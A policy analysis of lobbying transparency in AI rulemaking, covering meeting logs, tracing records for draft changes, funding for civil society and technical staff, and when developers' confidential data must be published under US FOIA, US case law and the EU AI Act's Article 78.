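A log could reduce influence in several ways. A drafter who knows that the public will see 20 meetings with developers and none with anyone else may invite other groups. A developer may drop a request that would embarrass it. Voters may also punish politicians who give in too easily, a mechanism Zerbini (2026) models formally in *The case for lobbying transparency*. But that mechanism is weak for rules written by agency staff or appointed experts, who are not elected.

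The available figures don't suggest a large change in who gets meetings. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* found that only 16% of the European Commission's logged meetings involved non-governmental organisations, a share that stayed constant throughout the current term. Spotlight on Corruption found that, under the previous British government, companies accounted for 92% of meetings at the Department for Business and Trade and civil society for 2%. A business department will naturally meet many businesses, and either imbalance might have been worse without a log, so these figures show only that an imbalance can persist after it becomes public.

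Publishing meeting logs also didn't remove the advantage over the content of rules, though it may have reduced it. Logeart's data come almost entirely from years when the Commission was already publishing its senior people's meetings, and organisations with meetings still did better.

The most favourable evidence comes from the American states. Flavin (2014), in *Citizens' opinions are represented more equally by elected officials*, used surveys to measure how far each state's policies were from the political views of richer and poorer citizens. The gap between rich and poor was smaller in states with stricter lobbying laws, but states that already treated citizens more equally may also be more willing to regulate lobbyists. Flavin's index of strictness combines disclosure requirements with bans on certain activities, so the bans could account for the whole result. *Incremental Lobby Reform*,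 another study of state laws, criticises earlier research for treating these two kinds of law as the same.

The European Commission recently extended its disclosure duty to all managers, which could provide a better test. The extension covers about 1,100 more officials, according to Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?*. Drafts, comments and final texts are available from before and after the change. Researchers could check whether companies' comments became less successful in policy areas where lobbyists had mostly dealt with managers rather than their superiors. They would have to allow for the Commission's growing interest in lighter regulation, which could increase companies' success over the same period.

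### Contact that moves out of the log

If developers switch from meetings to phone calls, a meeting log can make access look fairer when it hasn't changed. Suppose drafters hold 80 meetings a year with developers and 20 with civil society groups. After the agency starts a log, developers replace 40 of their meetings with calls, which the log doesn't cover. The log will list 40 meetings with developers and 20 with civil society groups, so civil society's share will appear to have risen from 20% to 33%, even though developers talk to the drafters as often as before.

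There are signs that officials avoid meeting logs by meeting elsewhere, but nobody seems to have measured how much. In 2010 the New York Times reported that White House officials had held hundreds of meetings with lobbyists at a nearby coffee shop, which kept the meetings out of the visitor logs. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Coffee Lobby* (2010) notes that officials had various good reasons to meet there but acknowledged that avoiding the record was sometimes one of them. According to Schwartz's *White House visitor logs are riddled with missing information and trivia*, Democrats later suggested at a congressional hearing that there was little solid evidence of deliberate avoidance.

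*Shadow Lobbyists*, by D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, provides stronger statistical evidence of unrecorded lobbying. They studied former congressional officials who joined American lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. People have to register only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their working time. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when it hired one of these officials, about as much as when it hired a typical registered lobbyist. Clients were apparently paying for something valuable that the register didn't cover. But the study measures revenue, not changes in laws or rules, and it doesn't show that these officials would have registered under a different law.

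A log for AI rules should therefore cover calls, messages and informal conversations as well as meetings. The Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended including WhatsApp messages and conversations at party conferences. Even this log would miss some of the most important discussions in the United States. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that the White House Accord approves regular meetings among the companies themselves to set safety standards. A log of officials' contacts would not record these meetings if no official attended.

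### Recording the request and the change

**A summary of what was said** lets other people answer the developer's argument. What it leaves out may depend on who writes it, since a developer may omit its weakest claim and an official may omit a promise they shouldn't have made. Under the Ethics and Integrity Commission's plan, lobbyists and the government would both enter their meetings on one website, so readers could compare the two accounts. No study reviewed here has tested whether fuller summaries change the content of rules.

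Publishing developers' suggested text would take little extra work, because the developers have already written it. It would reveal requests that a summary might describe as "technical feedback", and researchers could look for the developers' wording in the next draft. Campaigners were able to compare Google's and Microsoft's requests with the EU's Code of Practice only because they had obtained the companies' confidential papers.

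Matching words is not enough to detect influence, however. Excluding private citizens and anonymous commenters, Logeart found shared wording in 29% of comments, but the language model judged only 13% successful. Some of the matches were probably stock phrases. A developer that knows its text will be public can also explain the idea by phone and let the drafter choose the words.

**A tracing record** would deal with both problems. For every substantive change between two drafts, the drafters would list who asked for it and where, when it entered the text, and why they accepted it. They would also label the changes that staff thought of themselves.

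Logeart's figures show how much such a record could add. On average, the Commission changed about 10.7% of a draft's binding text after the comment period, and only about 10.7% of that changed text matched a comment. In a 10,000-word regulation, that would mean about 1,070 changed words, of which about 115 had a visible source. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 955 came from comments that the drafters paraphrased, private meetings, other officials or the drafters' own second thoughts.

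The notes to the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice came close to a tracing record, but they didn't include who had raised each objection or where. Adding these details would have taken little effort if the staff had noted them at the time. At 15 minutes per change, a rule with 200 changes would take about 50 hours.

Drafters write a tracing record about their own work, so a drafter who got an idea from a developer's slides could attribute it to a public comment that makes the same point. This is harder if the agency also keeps dated internal drafts and publishes them with the final rule. If a change entered the text the day after the meeting and the public comment arrived a week later, the comment can't have been the source. The record still wouldn't prove influence when several people had asked for the same thing, but it would provide the dates and names that most of the studies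 of rulemaking lacked.

### Equal workshops

A workshop for civil society groups lets drafters hear objections to what developers have told them. Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that this is more useful than hearing from additional developers.

The best reason to expect equal access to affect real rules is Logeart's finding that businesses' higher success rate came from those with direct access. If meetings themselves cause the success, they should help other groups too. But Logeart also used the 2019 change of Commission to examine why access worked, and found suggestive evidence that political connections, which a single afternoon workshop won't create, mattered more than the information organisations supplied.

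Timing and information matter at least as much as the number of invitations. The civil society workshop on the EU's Code came too late for major changes. Equal access would mean holding such a workshop in the same drafting round as the developers' workshop, and on the same draft. Ideally it would come a few days after the developers' workshop, so that participants could read a summary of the developers' arguments and answer them. The developers should then be able to reply, because critics can also be wrong.

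Access can also remain unequal when everyone receives the same invitations. The Center for Progressive Reform suggests that companies might lobby the White House at every opportunity partly to stretch public-interest groups' limited resources. If a developer has ten policy staff and a safety group has one, doubling the number of workshops may help the developer more.

### Public funding for other groups

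Public money could change who takes part by paying for the people and expertise that groups need to make use of an invitation, though it wouldn't reveal anything about developers' contacts with drafters. Carpenter and colleagues found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment on financial rules, which suggests that lack of money keeps some groups out. The EU already pays consumer groups and trade unions to take part in standards work, but there seems to be no study of whether these grants have changed any standard.

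Paying for staff time would solve only part of the problem in AI. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding partly because academic researchers often depend on companies for the computing power to study large models. A funded critic who can't test a model may have to accept the developer's description of the results. Grants for computing and testing could therefore help more than grants for attending meetings.

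Funding from the regulator creates its own conflict of interest, since a group may hesitate to criticize the agency that pays its staff. A separate body could award multi-year grants and publish the criteria. That body would also have to decide which groups represent the public, and there is no neutral way to do this. Rotating the grants among groups with different views on AI would at least avoid creating a single official critic.

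### Technical staff of the regulator's own

Engineers who work for the regulator can check a developer's claims without having to win a public debate. In the model of a drafter and a biased developer, the drafter's lowest expected loss at a bias of 0.1 was 0.010. If the regulator's own engineers could narrow the right strictness to a range 0.2 wide, and the drafter chose the middle of that range, the expected loss would be 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, without any help from the developer. In-house engineers thus supply knowledge that the drafter would otherwise need from the developer, while a meeting log only records that dependence.

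The evidence outside the model comes mostly from interviews. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook escaped existing rules for years because enforcement officials didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. A former congressional staffer said extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that experts stop legislators from adopting unworkable rules, or that they bring the industry's assumptions with them.

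Who pays these experts, and where they work next, will affect which it is. According to Wei and colleagues, companies sometimes fund government positions for people with technical backgrounds, which could recreate the dependence inside the regulator. Interviewees also expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Transparency International UK found that 177 of the 604 jobs that former British ministers and senior officials took between January 2017 and June 2022 overlapped with their previous work in government. A drafter who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer even if the two never meet privately.

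A regulator could reduce these risks by paying its engineers from public funds, offering salaries closer to the industry's, and making them wait before joining companies they had regulated. Long waits would deter some good candidates, especially in a field where knowledge becomes outdated quickly. The engineers would also need access to unreleased models and test results, or they would know little more than outside critics.

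### Three objections to disclosure

#### Disclosure may make developers less candid

An engineer might admit in private that a safeguard fails half the time, but not if the admission will appear on a website two days later. The drafters would then lose information they needed. This is a good argument against publishing transcripts, but a weaker one against publishing the date, the participants and the change the developer requested. It is reasonable to expect a developer that wants to change a public rule to say so in public. Real secrets can be left out of the summary, with a note that something was omitted.

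There is little evidence on how much disclosure reduces candour. Scottish charities feared that Scotland's lobbying register would have a chilling effect but adapted to it without much trouble, according to *Opportunity knocks to change the Lobbying Act* (2021) by SCVO, which represents voluntary organisations in Scotland. Charities have fewer trade secrets than AI companies, so their experience is only mildly reassuring.

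#### Paperwork may hurt small groups most

Suppose it takes ten hours to learn the disclosure rules and half an hour to write each entry. A developer with 40 meetings a year would spend 30 hours, or 45 minutes per meeting. A charity with two meetings would spend 11 hours, or five and a half hours per meeting. The charity might decide that the meetings weren't worth that much time, in which case the log would widen the gap in access that it was meant to expose.

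The agency can spare small groups most of this work by writing the basic log entry itself and asking visitors only to correct it and attach their documents. Exempting small groups would be riskier, because a developer could fund one to speak on its behalf. The Ethics and Integrity Commission wants small organisations to register but would lower the cost with graduated fees.

#### A log may make unequal access look legitimate

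Officials can cite a complete log of 50 meetings with developers as proof that they have nothing to hide, and one worry is that this will reassure the public when it shouldn't. A survey experiment in Ireland by the political scientist Crepaz is evidence against that worry. Citizens who saw information about lobbying did not rate interest groups' trustworthiness and integrity any higher than citizens who hadn't seen it. The experiment had 569 participants in one country, and it doesn't show how officials behave once they have a log to cite.

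In Zerbini's model, interest groups that already have access prefer to use it without disclosure, but they may gain from disclosure rules overall because voters then blame politicians instead of the groups. Zerbini concludes that transparency may ultimately hurt voters. Similarly, a developer could say that it had made its request about an AI rule openly and that any mistake was the drafters' fault.

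A normal log lists only the meetings that took place. If it also listed the requests that officials refused, readers could see whether a safety group had asked for the same meeting as a developer and been turned down, and officials would find it harder to use the log as an excuse for unequal access.

### A sample log entry

Suppose a draft rule makes developers repeat all their safety tests after every change to a model. A developer meets the drafters to ask for an exception. In the British format, the entry (invented here, like the fuller one below) might be:

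| Official | Date | Organisation | Purpose of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of AI rules | 9 March 2027 | Developer A | To discuss AI evaluation requirements |

The fuller entry includes fields that Transparency International UK recommends, such as the form of the contact, the officials involved and any former officials the lobbyist employs. The other fields link the meeting to the text.

| Field | Entry |
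|---|---|
| Contact | No. 27-014, video call, 60 minutes, 9 March 2027; published 11 March |
| Stage | Second draft; comments close 30 March |
| Officials | Head of AI rules and two drafters, all named |
| Visitors | Two engineers and a lobbyist for Developer A, all named; the lobbyist left this agency in 2025 |
| Who asked | Developer A; the agency refused a safety group's request to discuss the same section |
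| Provision | Section 4(b): repeat all safety tests after every change to a model |
| Change requested | Test again only if the change uses more than 5% of the model's original training computation |
| Suggested text | Two sentences, attached |
| Reasons and evidence | Tests take six weeks, and engineers change the model weekly; slides attached, with results from three of ten trials |
| Left out | The names of two security tests, at the developer's request |
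| Agency's response | Asked for the other seven trials by 16 March |
| Later contact | Email of 15 March, attached; the developer declined to send the seven trials |
| Result, added with the third draft | Section 4(b) now has a 5% threshold, which first appeared in the internal draft of 17 March |
| Other sources of the change | Comment 41, received 12 March, asked for a 10% threshold |
| Drafters' reason | Repeating every test weekly is impossible |

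A safety group reading the bare entry would learn only that a meeting about evaluations took place. With the fuller entry, it would have 19 days to point out that a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so a threshold based on computation could exempt some of the most dangerous changes. It could propose a short set of tests after every change and the full set after large ones. If the third draft still had the 5% threshold, readers could see that the number came from Developer A's request, that the only other request in the record was for 10%, and that the drafters accepted 5% without seeing seven of the ten trials.

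## What may developers keep confidential?

In both the United States and the EU, developers can usually keep confidential the unpublished facts they volunteer to drafters. But US agencies generally have to publish the data they base a rule on, and the leading cases don't settle what an agency should do when that data is a developer's secret.

Drafters need some facts that would do harm if published. Knowing the price a developer pays for computing power would help its competitors, and a list of prompts that still get past a safeguard would help attackers. ACUS accepts that private conversations may be the only way to get some sensitive information, and notes that officials can face severe penalties for revealing certain kinds, such as tax returns. But if drafters weaken a safety test because of a figure that only they and the developer have seen, nobody else can check that figure for mistakes.

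### Secrets under the Freedom of Information Act

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information, but the Act doesn't define "confidential". According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, courts after 1974 mostly asked whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

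The Supreme Court dropped the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper publisher had asked the government how much each of more than 321,000 shops received in food stamps. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the government to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

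A developer therefore doesn't have to show that publication would hurt it. Dropping that requirement changed less than it seems for volunteered information, because since 1992 the D.C. Circuit had protected anything a company volunteered and didn't customarily publish.

Agencies can still set the terms of confidentiality in advance. The Department of Justice advises that information loses its confidential character if the agency told the company beforehand that it would publish the information. An agency that asks developers about the cost of testing could announce that it will publish the totals. EPA (2015) describes how the agency similarly used notice and comment to decide which figures in greenhouse gas reports could be confidential. The EPA proposed sorting the data into 22 categories, and the FTC's *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2010) warned that three of the categories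 the EPA planned to publish might contain sensitive competitive information. Companies had to file those reports, but a developer can ignore a voluntary request if it dislikes the terms.

An agency that publishes a company's secret without advance notice may be breaking the law. ACUS's *Protected Materials in Public Rulemaking Dockets* (2020) explains that the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids agencies to disclose confidential commercial information unless a statute or regulation authorises it.

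### The duty to publish the data behind a rule

In 1971 the EPA limited the dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. It based the limit partly on tests at existing plants, but revealed the details of those tests only in April 1972, four months after adopting the rule. An engineer working for a cement company then called the first tests "grossly erroneous" because of inaccurate sampling. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal wrote that an agency shouldn't base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. The D.C. Circuit didn't decide whether the engineer was right, but sent the case back for the EPA to answer him. Four years later, in *Home Box Office*, the court applied similar reasoning to private meetings.

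The D.C. Circuit also applied the duty to partly hidden studies in *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008). The FCC had allowed companies to send internet traffic over power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The FCC called the risk low, relying partly on five studies by its own staff. It released them only after adopting the rule, with passages blacked out. One visible heading read "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines). The court ordered the FCC to publish the full studies and take comments on them, because an agency that relies on part of a study can't hide the rest, even if it rejects what the hidden part says.

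One point in dispute was how quickly the signals weaken with distance. According to ARRL, the operators' league that won the case, one full study concluded that emissions from a line showed "virtually no decay" 230 metres from the device that fed the signal into it.

The duty is easy to avoid because it covers only material the agency relies on. Judge Tatel noted in a separate opinion that an agency may keep a staff study out of the record by not relying on it. A drafter persuaded by a developer's secret figure could likewise cite another reason for the rule.

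The duty also may not last. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, accepted it in the radio case as binding precedent but wrote that it stood on "a shaky legal foundation". Section 553 doesn't mention supporting data, and in *Vermont Yankee* the Supreme Court told courts not to add procedures to those in the statute. The majority answered that it was only enforcing the right to comment, which requires access to the studies. The majority's reading seems better, since people can't usefully criticise a test they know nothing about, but the present Supreme Court might disagree.

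Brooker (2016), in *Taking the Path Less Travelled*, suggested that if courts abandoned the duty, people could get the data through freedom of information requests. The radio operators' first request had produced one document, and their second produced the blacked-out studies after the FCC had adopted the rule. Since *Argus Leader*, such requests have been a weaker substitute when the data belongs to a company, because the company no longer has to show that disclosure would harm it.

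In the cement and radio cases, the secret data came from the agency's own staff or contractors. The FCC hadn't claimed that the hidden passages contained trade secrets, and ACUS expressly doesn't address what happens when an agency relies on protected material. An agency that dropped a test because of a developer's confidential figure might therefore break one law by publishing the figure and another by withholding it. It could avoid the conflict by getting the developer's consent to publish or by not relying on the figure. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to guidance issued without a comment period.

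### Secrets under EU law

Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must release even commercially sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* (Wyatt, 2020) argues that this rarely helps outsiders. In the *Turco* case of 2008, the Court of Justice found an overriding interest in publishing legal advice on proposed legislation. But later judgments required the person requesting a document to prove "specific circumstances" that made transparency especially pressing, which is very hard to do without having read the document.

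If the Commission wanted to publish a developer's cost figures, it would probably have a better chance in court than a safety group trying to force it to. In February 2018, the EU's General Court let the European Medicines Agency release parts of its reports on a drug over the manufacturer's objections, although it called the agency's reasons "admittedly succinct". Two days later, it rejected a request by the campaign group Access Info for legal advice on the EU's migration agreement with Turkey, because the group's arguments were too general. The Court of Justice was more favourable to outsiders in its 2024 judgment on harmonised standards, but that case concerned finished rules, not a company's data.

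The public interest can't override the exception for public security. That makes sense for a list of working attacks, but it also gives developers a reason to describe ordinary test results as security information.

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act also requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect business secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. *Recital 167* gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

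*Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) argues that companies can use Article 78 to obstruct regulators by claiming trade secrets with little proof. This seems overstated, because the article mainly restricts what officials may do with information and doesn't let a developer refuse a necessary request just because the answer is secret. But a developer can still cause delay by disputing what is strictly necessary. Gauci is right that showing something to a regulator in confidence is very different from publishing it. The paper also cites a 2025 credit-scoring judgment in which the Court of Justice held that an authority or court, not the company, must decide whether a trade secret deserves protection. That case concerned a person's right to an explanation under data protection law, so it doesn't directly govern the drafting of AI rules.

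Neither Regulation 1049/2001 nor Article 78 requires drafters to publish the evidence behind a code. (Secrecy inside JTC 21 comes mostly from the standards bodies' own rules.) Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it. If they delete a developer's figures when a code is finished, nobody can check those figures when the code is revised.

### Limits on confidentiality

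Drafters could start by making developers justify secrecy for each passage. A U.S. federal regulation already requires companies to mark what is confidential and explain why in reasonable detail. A bare assertion of competitive harm generally isn't enough. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) suggests that agencies ask for both a redacted and a full version, so they can publish the redacted one immediately. Gauci would give companies 30 days to substantiate a claim, but participants in the EU's Code had only two weeks to comment on a draft. On a schedule that short, developers should submit their reasons with the document.

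A public summary should replace whatever the drafters leave out. EPA rules suggest publishing industry-wide totals or averages over several years. These hide less about each company in AI, where few companies build the most advanced models. If two developers report their testing costs and the agency publishes an average of $4 million, the one that reported $5 million can work out that the other reported $3 million. A range such as "$2 million to $6 million" would reveal less.

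Confidentiality should also have an expiry date. Under the eCFR regulation, it ends after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period. Ten years is too long for AI testing costs, which may be out of date in two, but a security weakness should stay secret until the developer has fixed it. In the EU, Article 78 would require drafters to delete the data before the expiry date unless they treated later review as a continuing need for it.

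Independent experts could inspect material that has to stay secret and publish only their conclusions. American trade law has a comparable procedure. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp*, companies on one side of a dispute over subsidised Thai steel applied to see the other side's business secrets under a protective order. The EPA wrote in the Federal Register (1994) that it often needed to share companies' confidential information during rulemaking, including with its contractors. The judges in the radio case read the FCC's hidden pages in private before they ruled. Experts reviewing an AI developer's records would need the skill to check them and enough other work not to depend on developers for contracts, and such people may be hard to find.

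The strictest limit would forbid drafters from weakening a requirement on the basis of material that neither the public nor an independent reviewer has seen. The developer decides whether to show its evidence, and it benefits if the drafters accept a claim without evidence. A US agency could adopt this limit voluntarily.

Evidence for a stricter rule needs different treatment, because it may include details of an attack that drafters can't safely publish. But a developer might also use secret evidence to raise its rivals' costs, so a reviewer should check that evidence too, even if an urgent safeguard has to take effect before the review is finished.

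A developer could get around the limit by making its secret claim before any draft exists, when there is no published requirement to weaken. Drafters could make this harder by listing the stricter options they rejected and explaining why. Drafters could still give a false reason, as they can under the *Portland Cement* duty.

### A test that costs $5 million

Suppose a draft rule requires a new safety test before each release. A developer tells the drafters privately that the test would cost $5 million per model and asks them to drop it. Its hypothetical estimate includes $3 million for the computing power to run the test 1,000 times, $1.5 million to write the testing software and $0.5 million for outside specialists.

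| Material | What the drafters should do |
|---|---|
| The $5 million total, its three parts and the number of runs | Publish it |
| Computing contracts, invoices and salaries | Show it to a reviewer, because competitors could use it |
| Test questions and successful attacks | Show it to a reviewer with security training, because attackers could use it |
| Any cost for which the developer allows neither | Disregard it |

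The EPA published costs in a similar way for the cement rule. Leventhal recounts that it estimated pollution controls would make up about 12% of the investment in a new plant of one type, and 5% or 7% of its operating costs, depending on the equipment. A percentage can hide a company's accounts, but not if the drafters also publish the amount. If they wrote that the test cost $5 million, or 2.5% of the cost of training the model, a competitor could work out that training had cost $200 million.

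A safety group reading the public part of the estimate might notice that the draft requires only 400 runs. If computing costs rise in proportion to the number of runs, computing would cost $1.2 million rather than $3 million. The reviewer might learn from the developer's plans that it would use the same software for three models, at $0.5 million each. The cost per model would then be $2.2 million ($1.2 million for computing and $0.5 million each for software and specialists). The developer's estimate would be more than twice the average cost of complying with the rule, even if the developer honestly reported what it expected to spend on its first model.

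The reviewer could publish the $2.2 million figure and the reason for the lower software cost without revealing any contract. This might not satisfy the *Portland Cement* duty, because commenters still couldn't see the underlying records.

If the developer allows neither publication nor review, the drafters should keep the test unless other evidence justifies dropping it. They could still estimate its cost by getting quotes from independent testing firms or asking for estimates with the next draft. But drafters can't forget a figure on request, and one who has heard "$5 million" may think of the test as expensive from then on. The drafters should therefore make the developer choose between publication and review before it tells them the figure.

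### What developers may stop sharing

Strict limits on confidentiality could make developers volunteer less information. The pre-2019 test for Exemption 4 reflected this concern by protecting information whose release would make it harder for the government to get more. ACUS notes that agencies often promise confidentiality to encourage companies to submit information. Without such promises, drafters might not learn that a rule is unworkable.

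How much a stricter agency would lose probably depends on the kind of information developers withhold. Drafters learn little from a claim nobody can check if the developer would save money by being believed. In Crawford and Sobel's model, they learn nothing once the developer's bias is large enough. A warning about an unfixed security weakness is more useful, and developers have less reason to invent one. Drafters could still act on that warning under the ban on using secret evidence to weaken rules, so the ban should discourage complaints about cost more than security reports.

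Review could also be too expensive for small developers. A $20,000 fee would be 0.4% of a disputed $5 million but 40% of a disputed $50,000. A start-up might give up a valid objection to save the fee, so the agency should pay for small companies' reviews.

Drafters depend less on voluntary disclosure if they can legally demand the records. The EPA could insist on publishing greenhouse gas data because companies had to report it. Officials working on a voluntary agreement like the White House Accord may have no such power, in which case a developer that dislikes their confidentiality terms can withhold its testing costs.
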